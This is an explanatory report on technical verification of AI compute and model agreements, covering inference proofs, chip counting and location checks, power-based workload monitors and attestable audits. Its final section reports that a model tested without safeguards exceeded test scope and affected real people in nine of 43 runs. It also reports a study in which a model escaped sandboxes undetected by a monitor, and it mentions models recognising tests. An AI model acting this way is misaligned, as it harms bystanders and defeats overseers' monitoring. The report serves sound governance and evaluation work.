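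An ordinary computer is enough because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, and each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them in the usual way takes 10¹² multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

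A × (B × r) = C × r

That takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ, because they match only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. With random numbers drawn from a billion possible values (and suitable arithmetic), a wrong table passes at most about once in a billion tries.

Modern proofs extend this idea to a whole program. In outline:

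1. The prover commits to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the intermediate results.
3. It hashes those commitments to get the random numbers for the checks. The prover can't know these numbers while it is doing the calculation, and the verifier doesn't have to send them.
4. It works out short answers to the checks and hides private values by mixing in further random numbers.
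5. The verifier tests the short answers against the commitments, the prompt and the model's answer.

A false proof isn't strictly impossible, but finding one should take far more computing power than anyone has.

Until recently, proving that a specific model produced a specific answer took far too long for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as protection against a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the output, but also lists checks on compliance with pacing rules as a possible use. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that such tools also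 protect a company from its own insiders, so developers have reason to build them even without a treaty.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Step | Cost |
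|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | about 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving, on one H100 chip | about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17–21 seconds on ordinary processors |
| Chip time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times across runs, about 94 times at the heaviest load |

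The comparison in the last row is with a compressed version of the model, which stores its numbers in eight bits, running on eight H100s. The proof size and checking time are for a fairly short request. AI agents often work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and proving an answer that depends on that much earlier text could take much more computation.

FlashProve uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts honest answers, rejects false ones and keeps the weights hidden. It doesn't guarantee that the running code, the Lean version and the paper describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. The prover program also hasn't been formally checked. A bug there shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it might leak information about the weights, which is what the model's developer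 would worry about most.

An operator wouldn't have to prove every answer. Proving one in 1,000 would add 72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2% to the site's inference compute, or 9.4% at the heaviest load. At one in 10,000, the increase would be below 1%. If a site gave 3 million answers a day, proving 3,000 of them would, by the sampling formula, give a 95% chance of exposing an operator that had used another model for one answer in 1,000. Recomputing the same sample would take much less compute, adding at most about 0.1%, but with proofs the weights never have to leave the operator's machines.

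As with training segments, sampling works only if the operator commits to its records before the draw. Those records must cover the weights and every prompt and answer, including the seed and settings used to produce each answer. In this example, a 32-byte fingerprint per answer would total under 100 megabytes a day. The operator must not be able to predict or influence the draw, and the verifier must count a missing proof as a failure.

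The log also has to be complete. An operator could leave the forbidden model's answers out of it and still pass every check on the rest, so even a system based on proofs needs taps, or something similar, to count what leaves the data centre. A proof links an answer only to a commitment, so whoever safety-tested the model also has to confirm that the commitment came from the weights they tested.

### Ruling out other work on the same chips

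Suppose an operator uses 60% of its chips' time to run the approved model and the rest to train a new one. Every answer in the sample would be genuine and every proof valid, but FlashProve wouldn't reveal the training, because it only shows that the declared work took place. Baker and colleagues pointed out that checking whether the data centre did any other large-scale work is a separate task. One approach is to estimate how much computing the site could have done, for instance from its power use, and see whether the declared work accounts for it. Another is to make hidden training impractical.

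*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* takes the second approach. It suggests unplugging cables between racks, limiting the data that can pass through the remaining ones, erasing the machines at regular intervals, and recomputing a sample of the outputs. The first two measures work because training across many racks needs far more communication than answering questions does. Sending a million tokens of text per second takes about 4 megabytes per second. If a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights across several racks in the standard way, the racks would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes of updates at each step. At 4 megabytes per second, each step would take 14 hours and a run of 10,000 steps would take 16 years.

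Developers could compress the updates or exchange them less often, and a small fine-tuning run might fit in a single rack. The results of hidden work can also leave the site encoded in answers that look genuine. DiFR tolerates differences in up to 2% of tokens, and where honest runs differ, they usually have two or three plausible choices. If an operator could choose freely among three tokens in 2% of positions, it could hide about 0.03 bits per token, or 4 kilobytes in a million tokens. At a million tokens a second, a site would need about 19 months to smuggle out 200 gigabytes of weights, but only seven hours for a 100-megabyte set of fine-tuning adjustments.

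This hidden channel would be about 0.2% of the output's maximum capacity if the model chooses from 128,000 possible tokens. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* aims for less than 0.01%, and expects that limit to stop developers from sneaking out the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning. If both percentages are shares of total capacity, the tolerance for honest noise would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 20. Matching the verifier's hardware and software to the operator's would help by removing much of that noise.

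Erasing the machines' memory can interrupt hidden training, since a run can't continue if its weights are gone. The verifier can confirm the wipe with a proof of erasure, the same test that could clear an AI inspector's machine. The verifier fills the memory with random data and requests samples back, which must arrive too quickly for the operator to have fetched missing data from another machine. Afterwards, the operator reloads the approved weights, and the verifier checks their fingerprint.

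A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of chip memory. If the operator kept a hidden 200-gigabyte model there, 18% of the random data would be missing, and 30 requests would have a 99.7% chance of asking for at least one missing piece. Continuing to train a model of that size would take more space, about 1.6 terabytes, because common methods store about 16 bytes per weight.

Erasing data fast enough is difficult. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, so that developers can't upload a complete checkpoint between them. In five minutes, a link of 4 megabytes a second could carry 1.2 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the hidden model's weights. But Cankaya estimated that wiping working memory alone would take tens of minutes. In an early Amodo test, wiping one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.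 Keeping disks out of the inference racks would remove much of that storage. For now, though, erasure looks more useful for making sure a site starts clean than for interrupting a secret run every few minutes.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that any one of its strictest measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research. That exception is serious because many supporters of these measures want to slow automated AI research. Nobody has yet built a demonstration that reaches the required thresholds.

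### Whether to build inference checks first

Researchers disagree about how much of the field's effort should go into these methods. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario for an internationally agreed slowdown. According to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the scenario proposes starting with checks that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models, and adding checks on permitted training later.

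There is a good practical case for that order. Inference-only checks could support a global pause on training while letting data centres continue to serve customers. The tools for checking inference are also further along. FlashProve already works on a model with 400 billion weights, while proofs for the backward half of training were still an open problem in June. An early start matters most to those who want a pause soon, such as Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible.

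Lui accepts that inference checks are useful and that checking training is arguably harder, but she objects to staking most of the field's technical work and political effort on inference checks. Checks on training could enforce a limit, such as a maximum number of FLOP, while letting some training continue. That matters because governments may never agree to a complete pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to whom Lifland was replying, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow development without stopping it. Inference-only checks can't enforce a partial limit, because any training at the site would count as a violation.

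A long pause on training could also create a danger. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) relays Tom Davidson's criticism that the chips building up under the AI Futures Project's scenario would be like "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, the chips' owners could quickly switch them to the research it had held back. Checks on training wouldn't remove this risk, and Larsen suggests considering a version of the plan that limits the amount of compute instead.

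On the evidence so far, it makes sense to deploy inference checks first, but to start work on training checks without waiting for them. Much of the equipment, including taps and closed clusters, would serve both purposes. The methods specific to training need more time, and governments that reject a pause will need them from the start.

Neither approach shows what the model's answers are used for. A company can use an approved model to design its successor, and every answer will still pass the check. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a different first step towards pacing, set out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would verify the figures. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI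 research needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. The auditors would therefore need a reliable count of the company's chips, including any it did not report.

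## How could chips and their use be counted?

An auditor with a complete list of a company's chips would still need to know what the chips had been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of its chips' work, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then has to show that too little chip time is left over for a violation. The verifier doesn't need to recognise the forbidden work, because it can account for all the other work and see how much chip time remains.

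### A balance sheet for compute

Take a company that has bought 10,200 chips, of which inspectors can find 10,000. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. In practice it reaches about 40% of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Over 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the chips that the inspectors found can do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

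The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so these chips could reach the threshold in a month. Suppose the verifier can confirm declared work that explains 95% of their capacity. The account would look like this:

| Line | Example | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | 10,200 chips | Factory and sales records |
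| Chips located | 10,000 chips | Inspections and location checks |
| Capacity available | 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips × speed × time |
| Capacity explained by declared work | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Recomputation, proofs and meters |
| Remainder | 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Subtraction |

The 5% remainder is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. That is enough to train a model with 10 billion weights on more than 8 trillion tokens, by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. A developer who used the whole remainder for one hidden run would take 20 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the account rules out a quick, large run on these chips.

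An account of compute use can't rule out fine-tuning. Training a model with 100 billion weights on another billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute left unaccounted for. A developer could therefore remove a model's safeguards after its safety test without leaving a visible gap in the account.

A fixed percentage also allows more unexplained computing as companies grow. With 200,000 chips, an unexplained 5% would be enough for a new 10²⁵ FLOP run every month. An agreement would work better if it capped the unexplained amount in FLOP. Under a cap of 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month, the owner of 200,000 chips would have to explain 99.75% of their capacity.

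The 200 missing chips could add another 2 × 10²³ FLOP a month. The verifier can investigate unexplained hours on chips it knows about, but it can't meter the missing ones until it finds them.

The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. If the developer's engineers reach 45%, the same chips have 12.5% more capacity, which is over twice the 5% remainder. Capacity also depends on the number format, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Chips that generate text often run at a small share of their top speed even when fully busy, because they spend so much time reading weights from memory. If they reached only 10%, a month of inference, truthfully reported, would account for just a quarter of the capacity in the table.

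Counting chip-hours avoids some of this trouble. The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if 5% are unverified, 360,000 chip-hours remain. The verifier can multiply those hours by the fastest speed it considers plausible to get an upper limit on hidden work. But the operator could hide hours by exaggerating how long its honest jobs took, so the verifier would need to time some of those jobs when it reruns them. Scher and Thiergart warn that, with most ways of classifying a chip's work, it is hard to show that the unverified hours are too few for a violation.

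### Tracing chips from the factory to the rack

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, which is harder. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few factories to watch. The verifier would establish where each chip is and then keep track of it. Tracking could begin when a new chip leaves the factory, but for older chips the verifier would have to start with the owners' declarations and inspect their sites.

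Inspections need no new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The owner, and probably its government, would have to let them in.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a site's list were missing, checking 300 random serial numbers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The operator might move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors would need cameras or simultaneous visits.

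Serial numbers are only useful if each chip has its own and the owner can't change it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, a tool for monitoring large numbers of chips, once had a bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for the company's GB200 chips, according to its release notes. An auditor who relied on that inventory might have counted two chips as one. A later version added inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature, so a recipient can detect whether the operator has edited them.

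The account must also record chips that leave service. If an operator falsely wrote off 500 working chips as broken, it would have as much hidden capacity as the 5% remainder could provide. Inspectors might therefore want to see the broken chips or watch the operator destroy them. A chip that stops reporting should stay on the list until someone explains why it stopped.

A sales record proves little once a chip has changed hands, as smuggling shows. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example and ran equally well, they could do about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, enough for 45 training runs at the EU threshold. Tavenner, who writes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),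 estimates that their combined compute equals that of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

Scher and Thiergart caution against ignoring small data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. An agreement that exempted such sites would save inspectors a lot of work, but it would also give developers a reason to use them.

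### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key, which proves which chip answered.
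3. The landmark measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Real signals take longer because light loses about a third of its speed in optical fibre and cables don't run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit.

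An operator can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make a distant chip reply sooner. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might mean the chip was smuggled or the network was congested.

All this depends on the private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart identify its theft as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could use another machine near the landmark to respond in place of a chip on the other side of the world.

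The costs of location verification look modest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research that found fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who thinks Nvidia could add the feature by updating the chips' built-in software. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips.

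CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light, 20 miles adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip, so a slight delay in the chip or the network can distort the result. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia, but often not which Malaysian data centre it is in. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips on a site's declared list were there.

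The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, because a customer abroad can rent it over the internet without slowing its reply to the landmark. Location checks can help count the chips located, which is the second line of the balance sheet, but they provide no evidence about what those chips did.

### Location rules and products in late 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring exporters to show that their AI chips have not been diverted. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. By December 9 the act was in the House's final version of the bill, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) said Congress was on track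 to pass the package within days.

The most detailed version of the rules is the text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House bill in June, which Congress may since have changed. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. It could choose among several kinds:

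- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from a reliable company, normally one with US headquarters, that all the chips are accounted for and that it has kept control of them;
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

These methods provide very different levels of assurance. A company's statement about chips under its own control is close to self-reporting, though the company would have to show that its control was continuous and secure. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the law's value for verification would depend heavily on the regulations that follow.

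A power to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip would help with compute accounting. Officials could also demand the information they need from anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips. No public verifier has had such a register for AI chips across many countries.

The US register would still leave out much of the world's compute, because Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States. An institute checking an American developer's training claim would need another source for the chips the developer uses in the United States. It also couldn't rely on the register to cover chips that Chinese companies design and use in China.

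The text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing that would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, or physical changes to chips for location checks. The department could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much, but it would first have to give Congress a quantitative justification.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

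On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets operators verify each chip's identity and location. This would make their customers' chips easier for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to audit. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came as Nvidia's chief executive was about to face questions from Congress about smuggling.

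The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts, which chip models are covered or how many of its chips are in use. An auditor therefore can't tell what share of those chips the tool covers.

### Metering a chip from outside

After locating the chips, the verifier has to find out how much work they did. Electricity use provides a rough check. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power for 30 days would use about 5 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the site. Consumption that high would be hard to reconcile with an operator's declaration that its chips were mostly idle.

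A site meter is less useful for finding a small remainder. Five per cent of the chips' electricity is about 250 megawatt-hours a month, and the weather could easily change the cooling load by a similar amount. The verifier would learn more by measuring each chip separately, because a chip's current also varies from moment to moment with the kind of work it is doing.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures the current without cutting into it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work) while it was idle, training a model or running one (inference). He trained a detector only on the two permitted activities, idling and inference, and it flagged anything that looked different. The detector was given no examples of forbidden training,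 so a verifier wouldn't need to predict how someone might cheat.

The detector examined the current in short windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

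These results are strong, and no other method for ruling out hidden training has shown such fast detection. Even with a perfect score on 188 episodes, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. An operator with more time might also invent a better disguise.

False alarms would be a serious problem at the scale of a data centre. With a separate monitor on each of 10,000 chips, one alarm per 8.8 hours becomes

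10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,140 alarms an hour

An honest operator's site would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, or one every three seconds. This estimate is based on one false alarm in 8.8 hours, so the true rate could be very different. If false alarms happen independently at a constant rate, the site could produce anywhere from about 30 to 6,300 an hour. Much longer recordings of permitted work would narrow the range.

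A large training run needs thousands of chips running together, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at the same time. That should remove most random errors. It wouldn't help if the false alarms shared a cause, such as a software update that changed every chip's power use at once. It would also make a small fine-tuning run easier to miss.

The detector depends even more on its reference recording, the sample from which it learns what permitted work looks like. An incomplete recording causes obvious problems. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the verifier may not notice it. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector may learn to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later, without raising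 any false alarms on the declared work that would alert the verifier.

So the verifier would have to control how the recording is made. It could use a proof of erasure to check that the machines contain only the approved model before recording starts. It would also need a new recording whenever the operator introduced a different model or changed the software enough to alter the electrical current. Each new recording would give the operator another chance to corrupt the reference recording.

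In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that power readings alone would probably not be enough to classify a chip's work if a determined state tried to evade detection. They thought the method might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled readings. Kimpson's experiment supports both views. A simple outside measurement contained plenty of information, but the detector was only as trustworthy as its labelled examples.

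The test was also narrower than the data-centre claim, because Kimpson looked only for training. Running an unapproved model could produce a current much like that of the approved one. The coil would show that the chips weren't training between the answers the verifier had checked by recomputation or proofs.

### Metering a chip from inside

With an external meter, a verifier has to infer what a chip is doing. The chip could instead report this itself, but the verifier would need a reason to believe the report. Attestation, a signed statement about the code the chip is running, provides part of that reason.

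Fleet Intelligence already uses a basic form of it. According to Nvidia, a small program on the operator's server queries the chip for measurements of its built-in software and configuration. The chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values the company created when it built the software, and returns a pass or a fail. The tool runs this check daily or at the operator's request.

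A pass is evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. It doesn't show which AI model the chip ran. The program also collects readings such as power use, temperature and how busy the chip is, which an auditor could use to estimate roughly how much the chip was used. But the program runs on the operator's own server, so the auditor would need some assurance that the operator hadn't changed the readings.

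Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it supports attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A verifier would need to rely more on inspections and outside meters for older chips.

Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Attestation lets another party check which program is inside. Scher and Thiergart propose using this to run a safety test on a secret model and then confirm that the deployed model has the same code and weights. To account for chip use, the parties might also agree to run a metering program on the same equipment. It would record the fingerprint of the weights and the hours they were in use, and sign the total.

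An operator can also run its chips without the sealed environment, so a missing report can't count in the operator's favour. The sensible accounting rule would put every chip-hour without a valid report into the remainder. A chip that had genuinely failed would then use up some of the operator's allowance, which gives the operator a reason to repair it and explain the failure.

Evidence from today's chips has two weaknesses. First, the owner has physical possession of the chips, and Scher and Thiergart, like the UN board, doubt that they would withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Second, the verifier must trust the manufacturer. Nvidia, for example, issues the certificates, supplies the reference values and runs the verification service for its own chips. An American export inspector may accept that, but a Chinese institute would have to trust an American company.

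Petrie and colleagues developed a proposal for a stronger mechanism, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), in reports from 2024 and 2025. A separate secure processor would sit beside the AI chip and carry out rules that the parties had agreed on. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. A sealed enclosure would surround the processor and the chip, and would destroy the chip if it detected an attempt to break in.

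Recent chips can already hold private keys, sign measurements and run programs in a protected environment, but engineers would still have to design the enclosure, the secure processor's connection to the AI chip and the software that checks memory against a declared workload. They would also have to show that the processor could handle the traffic without slowing the AI chip too much, and that a knock or a power cut wouldn't cause the enclosure to destroy expensive equipment.

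Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Without retrofitting, verifiers would have no meter on the millions of chips already in use. The Chip Security Act is unlikely to fund this work or require companies to do it if the final law keeps Huizenga's limit on hardware changes.

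Cankaya's objection to relying on chips that both rivals trust also applies to FlexHEG. A government that took a secure processor apart to check for tampering would trigger the enclosure's tamper response. The parties could inspect a random sample of processors destructively before installing the rest, but a government might still worry about a flaw that its experts can't recognise. A current sensor is much simpler than a secure processor, and each side can bring its own.

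## How could one institute trust an evaluation that another body ran?

Chip counts and power readings can show how much computing a developer did, but they can't show what the resulting model is able to do. Governments need evaluations for that, and a small institute can't run them all itself. Suppose the British institute reports that a new model scored 12% on a test of finding security flaws, and the developer cites the score as grounds for releasing it. An official in Tokyo or Nairobi who wants to rely on that result has to believe five things:

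- the tested model is the one that the developer released;
- the testers ran the test that the parties had agreed on;
- the testers drew out the model's full ability;
- the report gives the score that the model actually got;
- the model did not behave differently because it recognised a test.

Secure hardware can provide good evidence about the model's identity, the test and the score. It can't show whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability, or whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Suppose the official is 95% sure of each of the three claims that hardware can check, and 70% sure of each of the other two. If these doubts are independent, the official should be 42% sure that all five claims hold. Perfect hardware would raise that to 49%.

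### Testing a secret model with secret questions

The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the testers want to do the same with their questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that protects both secrets by running the test in an enclave, the sealed part of a machine that confidential computing provides. It works as follows:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
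2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of keys, one for locking data and one for unlocking it. The unlocking key never leaves the enclave. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the software image and the locking key.
3. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them. The tester does the same with the test program and the questions.
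4. The enclave decrypts the files, takes their fingerprints and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops the test program or the model from tampering with the rest of the enclave.
5. Only the overall score comes out. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions, and the enclave publishes this statement in a public log.
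6. When the developer offers the model to users, it runs the model in another enclave. That enclave compares the fingerprint of the weights with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

A developer who submitted a weaker model for the test, or fine-tuned the model afterwards, could not match the fingerprint in the log. A test with 500 right-or-wrong questions has 501 possible scores, so each run reveals only about nine bits of information on the weights.

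The last step requires the developer to run its whole service in enclaves. FlashProve might be an alternative, because its proofs tie each answer to a commitment to the weights. If the enclave calculated the same commitment during the test, a verifier could check that a sample of the released model's answers came from the tested weights, without the developer having to serve every user from an enclave.

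An institute that hasn't seen the questions still has to trust the regulator who approved them, because a fingerprint can't show whether a test is any good. The tester could publish the questions once it stops using them, and anyone could then check them against the fingerprint.

The developer might also test 20 slightly different versions of its model and release the one with the most convenient score. If a model gets half of 500 questions right, chance alone typically moves the score by about two percentage points, so the luckiest of 20 versions could score about four points away from the average. An institute should ask for every result in the log, including those for versions the developer never released, and ask about any test that started but has no published result.

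Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They ran three tests of 500 prompts each, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave ran only on ordinary processors and had little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The accuracy figures below come from the general-knowledge test.

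| Set-up | Tokens a second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, one GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model down only slightly, but it required a machine twice as large, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the extra expense came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. The paper puts the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for four processor cores outside an enclave. At the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost nearly 50 times as much per token as the GPU.

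A test that used a million tokens would take more than six days on one such machine and cost $58. That is affordable for a short list of questions. Testing an AI agent on 100 tasks of 300,000 tokens each would take over six months, unless the tester rented many machines. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. But they noted in 2025 that the secure mode on GPUs couldn't span several chips, and the largest models need more than one.

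The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full model on a GPU, partly because of the compression and partly because it could take in less text at once. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because if the compressed model also scored lower on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer's full model would seem safer than it is.

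The prototype used a public model and public tests, so it had no secrets to protect, and the paper describes no trial with a government institute or an AI company. The prototype also relied on AWS to make the secure hardware honestly. The parties could run the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, and each institute could decide whose signature to trust. But every extra enclave would hold another copy of the weights and the questions. If each of three enclaves independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three gave false results would be 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one leaked would be 14%. MIRI expects minimal versions of such secure tests to be available soon, though its doubts that today's chips could withstand an attack by a state also apply to these tests.

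### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

If a model finds a security flaw, it has the ability to do so, but failing to find one doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

A report that a model never completed a task means little unless it gives the number of attempts. If a model can complete a task in 2% of attempts, the chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.98ⁿ. Testers who try ten times therefore have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. A criminal needs only one success and can easily make 200 attempts.

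Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards. Otherwise a low score may only show that the safeguards worked during the test, and a thief who copied the weights could remove any safeguards the developer had trained into them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off. The testers also gave the model internet access, which was standard in their cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. An institute with this kind of access therefore also needs the skill to contain the model.

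A model can still refuse a task when its safeguards are switched off. AISI asked a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, also without safeguards, to escape from simulated sandboxes while a program monitored its actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results. The model refused in 64% of all test runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. Two honest reports on the same runs could therefore give 45% or 16%, depending on whether they were meant to measure what the model could do or what it agreed to do.

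Fine-tuning provides a stronger check. The testers briefly train the model on worked examples of the task, then test it again. If 50 examples raise the score from 12% to 60%, the model probably had most of the ability already, because 50 examples are usually too few to teach a difficult skill. A low score after fine-tuning is much better evidence of inability than a low score before it. The developer has to let the testers train a copy of the model, either on its own machines or in a closed cluster, but it doesn't have to hand over the weights.

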